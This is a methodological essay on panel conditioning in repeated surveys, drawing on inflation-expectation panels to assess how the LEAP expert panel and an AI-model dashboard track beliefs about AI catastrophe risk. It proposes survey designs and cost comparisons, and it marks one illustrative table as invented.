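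### What repeated questioning did to other panels

Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, studied the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which interviews about 1,300 Americans a month, each for up to twelve months in a row. About 150 people are new each month, so every month's answers come from both new and repeat participants. Using data from 2013 to 2020, Kim and Binder estimated how a person's answers change with each further interview, controlling for that person's usual level and the date.

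People's forecasts of inflation over the coming year were 1.2 percentage points lower in their second interview than in their first, and 2.6 points lower by their twelfth. By then, the range they thought inflation would probably be in had also narrowed by 34%. Kim and Binder used only people who completed all twelve interviews, so that dropouts wouldn't affect the result, but they found similar effects among people who skipped months and people who took part six times or fewer.

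Much of this looks like learning. Americans usually expect more inflation than they get, so lower forecasts were more accurate, and the average error was 4.3 points smaller by the twelfth interview. People who were very unsure at the start changed their forecasts most. Those who had more education, had higher incomes or could answer a test question about inflation changed theirs less. People's expectations about their own earnings changed much less, presumably because they already knew a lot about their earnings.

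A larger European study gives a less favourable picture of experienced respondents. In *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, Gautier and Montornès (2025) analysed more than 950,000 responses to the European Central Bank's monthly consumer survey, from about 100,000 people in 11 countries. After a year of taking part, people's inflation expectations were about two percentage points lower than at their first interview. Better forecasting could explain only about half of the fall. Experienced respondents also became more likely to say that prices would not change, and they spread their probabilities over fewer of the available ranges, which may mean they were putting in less effort.

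Gautier and Montornès also found that experienced respondents had become more optimistic about the economy in general, expecting lower unemployment and faster growth, but not significantly more optimistic about their own income or spending. A similar shift in an AI panel would lower members' estimates of the risk of catastrophe even if they had learned nothing about AI.

Opinion panels show much weaker effects. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes a randomised experiment with members of its American Trends Panel. After all the participants had answered a survey about news and media in November 2019, Pew invited 10,855 of them to six more surveys on the subject and sent the other 1,000 none. In August 2020, both groups and a set of new recruits answered some of the same questions.

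Fifty per cent of the frequently surveyed group said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those whom Pew Research Center had left alone. This is the opposite of what we would expect if questions about the news made people follow it more. Pew thinks the most likely explanation is that people answered more honestly as they came to trust the organisation, though it accepts that tiredness could produce the same result. Without a record of what people read and watched, we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

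Pew also compared members who had joined the panel at different times between 2014 and 2020. None of its 20 comparisons showed a detectable effect of length of membership on which party people identified with. The newest members were consistently four to seven percentage points less likely to be registered to vote, so joining the panel probably prompted a few people to register.

These results are reassuring about attitudes that people have held for years, but Pew's panel covers many subjects, while an AI panel returns to the same one every month. A well-run panel can manage the risk, but conditioning is likely to be more pronounced in longitudinal studies, according to *Panel Conditioning* (2023), a research brief from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

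Training experiments show that people's use of probabilities is fairly easy to change. The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament from which most superforecasters come, gave some of its volunteers less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang and his co-authors reported in 2016 that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with untrained volunteers. Volunteers who practised more also did better, though the organisers had not assigned practice at random. A panel member who makes dozens of forecasts and then sees the outcomes is getting some of the lessons that a training course would teach.

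### Would AI experts react like consumers?

People who start out better informed seem to change their answers less when surveyed again. Only 52% of the New York Fed's consumer respondents knew that savings earning 1% lose buying power when inflation is 2%. Kim and Binder found that executives in a quarterly survey of US firms lowered their inflation forecasts by only 0.2 to 0.33 points over six months, compared with about 2.2 points among households.

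Longer gaps between surveys may also have helped keep the executives' answers steady. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which interviews people twice, six months apart, the second answer averaged only 0.3 points lower. LEAP asks about AI every month, but nine months passed before it first repeated a question.

Professional economists are the closest comparison. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Clements found no significant difference between newcomers' and experienced members' average forecasts of growth and inflation. But newcomers were less certain. In fourth-quarter surveys, the variance of their inflation forecasts was higher by about half its usual level. The survey gained only 1.4 members a quarter on average, and they were not randomly chosen. Experience may therefore have made members more confident, or the newcomers may have already been more cautious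 people.

All of these surveys concern inflation and growth, for which governments publish official figures. There is no official figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe. An expert who looks for one will find estimates from well below 1% to above 90%, and the closest thing to an official figure may be the panel's own median. The two-point falls among consumers are therefore weak evidence of how far an AI panel's estimates would move, or even in which direction.

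Two findings probably carry over to expert panels on AI. Both consumers and professionals stated narrower ranges as they gained experience with a survey, and people with the weakest initial views changed them most. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't guarantee a firm view about catastrophe. An economist who studies wages and had never thought about extinction before joining LEAP may be more like the New York Fed's consumers in this respect than like a safety researcher who has argued about extinction for ten years.

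### LEAP's exposure to conditioning

LEAP gives its members many reasons to think about AI between surveys. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which is probably an underestimate because, as Murphy and colleagues explain, the clock stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to research an answer. Experts' written explanations average 92 words per question, enough to make them think harder and to give them a position to defend later.

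Members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the institute reports the results, and the institute plans to show them how accurate they have been. Prizes for accuracy reward extra research. Some of LEAP's questions ask what share of the panel will agree with a statement in 2030, which gives members who want to score well a good reason to study what the others think. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background information could lead to correlated forecasts or echo chambers.

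No one appears to have published a test of conditioning in LEAP yet. Murphy and colleagues list attrition among the project's limitations. They also describe experiments on the survey's default values and the order of its answer options, and plan more on question wording. None of these experiments would show whether taking earlier surveys affects later answers.

It is hard to tell from LEAP's existing data whether being asked again changes what members believe. Most members started within a few months of each other, so by the spring of 2026 nearly everyone had the same amount of experience, and there were no newcomers to compare them with. Some members have skipped more surveys than others, but they may also differ in other ways. The public group is a poor baseline even in Wave 1, because most of its members had already taken part in the institute's earlier studies.

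A separate project by several of the same researchers comes closest to comparing LEAP's members with outsiders. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. LEAP's members answered a shortened version in February and early March. The table shows the median probability each group gave to rapid AI progress, with the number of people in brackets.

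| Group | Separate sample | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (69) | 20% (54) |
| AI industry and policy | 15% (52) | 23% (126) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (38) | 15% (55) |
| Public | 19% (401) | 20% (706) |

LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the separate sample did. Karger and colleagues suggest that the samples may contain different kinds of people, or that the later date of LEAP's survey made a difference. Answering LEAP surveys for eight months may also have changed the economists' beliefs. But the consumer studies suggest that repeated surveys would have changed the public's answers most, and the public's median is almost the same in both samples. The two groups of economists also gave similar median forecasts for US growth in 2030 if progress is rapid, 3.3% in the separate sample and 3.0% in LEAP. The comparison is a reason to run a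 proper test, but it is weak evidence of conditioning.

Conditioning might also have contributed to the rise in LEAP participants' ratings of AI's impact between Waves 1 and 8. Groups that spend longer on each survey raised their ratings more, with superforecasters highest on both measures and the public lowest. This pattern would appear if working on the surveys had changed people's minds. However, the two orders would match by chance one time in six with only three groups, and superforecasters differ from the public in many other ways. Superforecasters also had the most practice with probabilities before LEAP began, so practice from the surveys is unlikely to be why their ratings rose most.

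### Considered answers or typical ones?

Conditioning may, however, improve the answers. The New York Fed's respondents became more accurate, and a government that consults experts about AI would presumably rather have a forecast from someone who has spent a year on the subject than that person's first guess.

Kim and Binder consider whether repeated surveys made people better at reporting their beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves. If so, later answers describe the population better than first answers do. Kim and Binder think it's more likely that people learned and changed their beliefs, partly because the gap between new and experienced respondents varied with economic conditions, but they can't rule out that both happened.

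If people did learn, the opposite conclusion follows, because experienced members know things that the rest of the population does not. According to *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025), respondents stop being representative after their first survey, and analysts should not use their later answers. Under that rule, LEAP's analysts would discard every answer after a member's first survey, so it would lose the repeated answers that make it a panel. The rule is too strict for anyone who wants a well-informed forecast, but it is a fair objection to a headline about what "AI experts" think. Most AI experts have never had to write down reasons for their forecasts every month, and nobody has shown that they would give the same answers as those who have.

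Conditioning may distort trends as well as levels. Economists at the New York Fed have argued that it should cancel out when analysts compare one month with the next, because people join and leave their survey at a steady rate, which keeps average experience constant. Kim and Binder reply that new and experienced respondents react differently to the same events. When oil prices halved in 2014 and early 2015, newcomers' inflation expectations responded about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced members. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, newcomers expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while everyone else expected 2.4%.

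The experienced respondents were closer to the truth in March 2020, but a central bank that listened only to them would not have known how alarmed ordinary people were. An AI panel could similarly miss a change in expert opinion after a serious accident. Members who had already written several times about such accidents might barely change their estimates, while experts outside the panel changed theirs a great deal. The two groups would then really disagree, but the panel's results would show only its members' views.

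LEAP's members first answered the questions about catastrophe in Wave 9, after almost a year of surveys, so their median of 5% for 2100 may differ from what they would have said on joining. Later changes could be easier to interpret, since Gautier and Montornès found that the effect of experience stopped growing after about twelve surveys. But their respondents had answered the same questions every month, whereas LEAP's members have answered the catastrophe question only once. Any tendency to look up the subject afterwards, or to stick to their first figure, will first show up when the institute asks it again.

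## Can the two designs be combined?

Organisers can add new members to a panel, or include some earlier respondents when they survey a new sample. Either way, they get both repeat and new respondents, and the best mix depends on what they want to know.

Researchers need a new sample to find out what people in the field believe now, because a panel is drawn from those who were in the field when it began and gradually becomes out of date. They need to survey the same people at both dates to find out whether individuals are revising their estimates. To measure how an event changed beliefs, they need panel waves shortly before and after it, since a year-long gap would mix in the effects of everything else that happened.

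Events are awkward because nobody knows when to schedule the waves, and some arrive in the middle of one, as METR's result for Mythos did during LEAP's Wave 8. Comparing members who answered before the news with members who answered after it would be risky, since people who put off a survey may differ from people who answer at once. Sending the invitations to random batches of members on different days would largely solve this. If the news split 400 experts into two random halves, and the organisers compared how much each half had changed since an earlier wave, they could detect an effect of about four points. (Like the other calculations below, this assumes a standard deviation of 23 points and a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two answers.)

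### Adding new people to a panel

A refreshment sample consists of new people whom the organisers add to a running panel. It replaces lost members and lets the organisers compare new members with old ones. LEAP lacks this comparison.

The meaning of a gap between old and new panel members depends on where the new members come from. If the institute recruited people from its 2025 lists who had not joined, old and new members would come from the same population. A gap between their answers on the same date would suggest conditioning or attrition, although people who ignored the first invitation may differ from those who accepted it. If the institute recruited only people who entered the field after 2025, the gap would also reflect any differences between them and earlier entrants. Recruiting from a single up-to-date list would mix the two groups of newcomers, so it would be better to sample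 each group separately.

Such samples would have to be fairly large. With 100 newcomers and 264 old members, the institute could reliably detect a gap in the average estimate of catastrophe only if it were about 7.5 points or more.

A rotating panel adds new people at every wave and gives each of them a fixed term. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations is a good model. About 150 people join each month and can stay for up to twelve months. The panel has about 1,300 respondents at a time, which implies an average stay of about 8.7 months (1,300/150). The mix of new and experienced respondents is roughly the same every month, so the average level of experience doesn't rise as it does in LEAP.

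The price of rotation is that fewer people overlap as the gap between waves grows. If everyone serves T waves, the share of one wave's members who are still there k waves later is 1 − k/T. With twelve-month terms, half are left after six months and none after a year. Writing P for that share, the standard error of the change in the average is

σ√(2(1 − Pρ)/n)

This equals the earlier panel formula when P is 1 and the separate-samples formula when P is 0. With 400 experts in each wave, the standard error is 0.7 points if all of them answer both waves, 1.1 points if two-thirds do and 1.6 points if none do.

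An AI panel would need longer terms than the Fed's, partly because the changes of interest are year-on-year and partly because it would run out of experts with shorter terms. At LEAP's 7% participation rate, replacing all 339 experts every year would take about 4,800 invitations, more than the 4,013 names on its lists. Three-year terms would need about 1,600 invitations a year and would keep up to two-thirds of the panel from one year to the next.

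Short terms require less commitment. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers forecasters $200 for a six-month term if they complete at least 80% of the surveys, which works out to between $8 and $17 a survey (*About the Forecasting Panel*). But someone who falls well behind in the second month has little reason to continue.

### Going back to earlier respondents

Researchers who run a large survey of new samples can also invite back some of the people who answered last time. The 2019 and 2022 follow-ups of ESPAI respondents did this, and Murphy and colleagues found no other repeated sample of AI experts before LEAP.

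Re-contacting people is cheap, and respondents who hear nothing between surveys have had little practice, but many of them don't reply. Only about a quarter of ESPAI's original respondents replied after three years, whereas LEAP kept at least two-thirds of its experts and superforecasters over nine months. It would make sense to re-contact respondents after about a year and to ask for a personal e-mail address in the first survey.

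### A plan for tracking beliefs about AI risk

Suppose an organisation runs a survey the size of ESPAI's 2023 wave every autumn and asks all 2,700 respondents the same question about catastrophe. It also asks for volunteers to take further surveys, and randomly assigns 1,100 of them to two groups of 550. The active group becomes a panel and answers every three months, while the waiting group is not contacted for a year.

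Finding 1,100 volunteers seems feasible, since they would be about 6% of the researchers invited, slightly below LEAP's 7%. If each group loses about a quarter of its members, as LEAP did over nine months, about 400 people in each will answer the next autumn, alongside a new sample of 2,700.

The averages below are invented. For the active and waiting groups, they cover only people who answered in both autumns.

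| Group | People | First autumn | Second autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new sample | 2,700 | 15% | not asked |
| Second new sample | 2,700 | not asked | 16% |
| Waiting group | 400 | 16% | 19% |
| Active group | 400 | 16% | 17% |

Four comparisons then separate the possible causes.

| What it measures | Comparison | Result (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the field | Second new sample minus first | +1 | 0.6 |
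| Changed minds | Waiting group's change | +3 | 0.7 |
| Conditioning | Active group's change minus waiting group's | −2 | 1.0 |
| Composition change | Change in the field minus waiting group's change | −2 | 0.9 |

An organisation with only one of the designs would have reported a rise of one point, which in the new samples was too small to distinguish from chance. In fact, people had become three points more worried. The new samples understated the change because less worried researchers had entered the field, and the panel understated it because of conditioning.

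Everyone in the active and waiting groups has an earlier answer, so the organisers can test for conditioning by comparing changes instead of levels. Detecting a three-point effect then takes about 370 people in each group, compared with 920 if the newcomers have never answered before.

The estimate of composition change assumes that volunteers changed their minds as much as everyone else in the first sample. This may be wrong, because people who volunteer for more surveys about AI might follow the news more closely. The organisers could check whether the volunteers' first answers and backgrounds were typical, but not whether their later changes were.

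The other weakness is that both groups have already answered the catastrophe question once, so the comparison misses any effect of that first survey. This effect could matter a lot. In the New York Fed's survey, respondents' inflation forecasts fell over twelve interviews, and nearly half of that fall had appeared by the second. The organisers could leave the catastrophe question out of the first survey for a few hundred randomly chosen volunteers and ask them a year later.

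### Two samples, some of the same questions

Nobody has run this plan on AI experts. The closest test is the study of AI's economic effects, in which Karger and colleagues compared their own sample's answers with LEAP's. Both groups gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast, overall and under each scenario, US economic growth, the share of adults working or looking for work, and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households.

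Both projects recruited highly cited economists, speakers at events on the economics of AI, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and used the same online platform to find members of the public. But economists made up 57% of the experts in the separate sample, compared with 23% in LEAP, and only LEAP had a group of computer scientists. The comparison doesn't include a count of people who answered both surveys.

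The table shows median forecasts, all in per cent.

| Question | Economists, separate | Economists, LEAP | AI industry and policy, separate | AI industry and policy, LEAP | Public, separate | Public, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow AI progress | 40 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Annual growth in 2030 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Annual growth in 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
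| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2030 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050, if progress is rapid | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 |

The samples nearly agreed about the economy in 2030 but disagreed about AI. A plausible reason is that government statistics give everyone the same starting point for forecasting growth or employment, but not for forecasting the pace of AI progress. Government statistics don't provide a shared starting point for catastrophe either, so the agreement on economic questions is little reason to expect a panel and a new sample to agree about the risk of catastrophe.

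Treating the separate survey as the first wave and LEAP as the second would make it appear that the median expert's probability of rapid progress had doubled from 10% to 20% in a few months. The different mix of professions can't fully explain this gap, because it also appears among economists alone. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, at least for economists, because the spread of their answers suggests that the ten-point gap between their medians in the two surveys has a standard error of about three points.

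In the separate sample, at least a quarter of every group gave slow progress a 60% chance or more, while in LEAP the cutoff for the top quarter of answers was between 30% and 40%, depending on the group. Answering questions about AI for months may have made LEAP members less sure that progress would be slow, or people who expect little from AI may have been less willing to join the panel.

The organisers came close to a design that could tell these explanations apart. When Karger and colleagues invited economists from a ranked list of authors on AI, they skipped every third name because those people had been invited to another project. If that project was LEAP, the list was split almost at random between a panel and a new sample. But too few people would have joined the panel for a useful comparison. The list went down to the 300th name, so about 100 people would have been invited to LEAP,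 and at its 9% participation rate for economists, about nine would have joined.

### What each design costs

LEAP pays experts the equivalent of $166.67 per survey. ESPAI paid about $36 per respondent in 2023, less than the $50 it offered, presumably because some people didn't claim the money. Most of the difference arises because LEAP's surveys take longer. LEAP pays its median expert about $3.80 a minute for 44 minutes, while ESPAI offered about $3.10 a minute for 16.

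A panel can still be the cheaper way to measure change, because separate samples need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many people. It is cheaper when

ρ > 1 − (cost of a new respondent's answer ÷ cost of a panel member's answer)

At $36 per answer from a new sample and $166.67 per answer from a panel, the panel is cheaper only if the correlation between a person's two answers is above 0.78. If the panel used a 16-minute questionnaire at LEAP's rate, each answer would cost about $61 and a correlation above 0.41 would be enough. Nobody has published this correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe, so which design is currently cheaper is unknown.

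The supply of researchers limits frequent surveys more than money does. Matching the precision of a 339-person panel would take about 1,700 new respondents per wave if the correlation is 0.8. At a 15% response rate, that means over 11,000 invitations per wave, or about 136,000 a year for a monthly survey. ESPAI had 18,459 working addresses in 2023, so each researcher would get about seven invitations a year, and the new samples would soon be full of people who had answered before.

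Payments under the plan for AI risk would total less than $300,000 a year, assuming $50 for each answer from the new sample and the waiting group and $61 for each of the panel's four short surveys. LEAP would pay its 339 experts $678,000 for a year of full participation, but it collects more information, including written reasons and forecasts on dozens of subjects. Neither figure includes staff time or the work of finding addresses.

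### Asking AI models every week

Four AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard re-estimate the probability of catastrophe every week, which few experts would agree to do. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation.

The institute chooses the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. With four models, the headline median is the average of the middle two. The table compares the figures for 10 September with the LEAP experts' medians from Wave 9, all in per cent.

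| Global catastrophe | AI models | Experts | Experts, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3 | 5 | 10 |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19 | 10 | 15 |

For 2050 and 2100, the models estimated a higher risk from AI than the experts did, even when the experts assumed rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the two sets of questions as similar, and the models answered three months later, so differences in the questions or timing may explain part of the gap.

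The dashboard also shows how the estimated risk depends on AI progress. If the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 is at the upper quartile of a model's own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts like this than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. He also notes that in the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

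The dashboard is a panel as long as the same four models answer, but it is tiny and represents no wider population. Models don't get bored, and they can't try to match their previous answers unless the institute shows them those answers.

Noise is also much easier to measure in models than in people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models ESPAI's general extinction question five times each, without web access. The reliability was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. Combined with the spread between models, this implies that one model's answers had a standard deviation of roughly four percentage points from run to run. If the dashboard's models are similarly noisy, a weekly change of a point or two could easily be noise. Asking each model five times and averaging the answers would more than halve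 the noise, whereas a person asked five times in a day will remember their first answer.

Models are subject to a form of panel conditioning because their answers can draw on what people have published. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks the typical answer of 10% plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written. The dashboard's models can search the web, so they may find LEAP's median and, unless the institute blocks it, last week's dashboard. If LEAP's experts became more worried, the models' estimates might rise too, without any new evidence about AI. Readers could then easily mistake a rise in both series for two independent pieces of evidence.

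The models' estimates also vary far less than people's. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for Kauk's models and from 0% to 70% for the AI researchers in ESPAI. A dashboard of models therefore doesn't show how divided the experts are.

Replacing a model changes the group being surveyed, and this probably shifts the overall estimate in a consistent direction. Kauk found no relationship between a model's release date and its estimate after allowing for price and other characteristics. But more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the small units of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16. Because the dashboard always uses the highest-scoring models, its headline estimate could rise gradually as better models replace weaker ones, even in a year without bad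 news.

Keeping the launch models permanently would prevent this but would reduce accuracy. In the tournament that Wilson describes, the ten best AI systems almost matched the professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 systems was about 12 points per question behind. So the institute has good reason to replace models, and it can measure the effect by running the old and new ones on the same date.

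Suppose four models' forecasts one week are 2%, 5%, 7% and 8%, for a median of 6%. The next week the 5% forecast rises to 6%, and the median becomes 6.5%. That day a new model with a forecast of 9% replaces the one at 2%, and the published median becomes 7.5%. Of the 1.5-point rise, half a point came from the changed forecast and one point from the replacement. The institute could publish a second line without these jumps by adding up only the changes within each fixed set of models. It would have to run each new model alongside the one it replaces before the old model's developer withdraws it.
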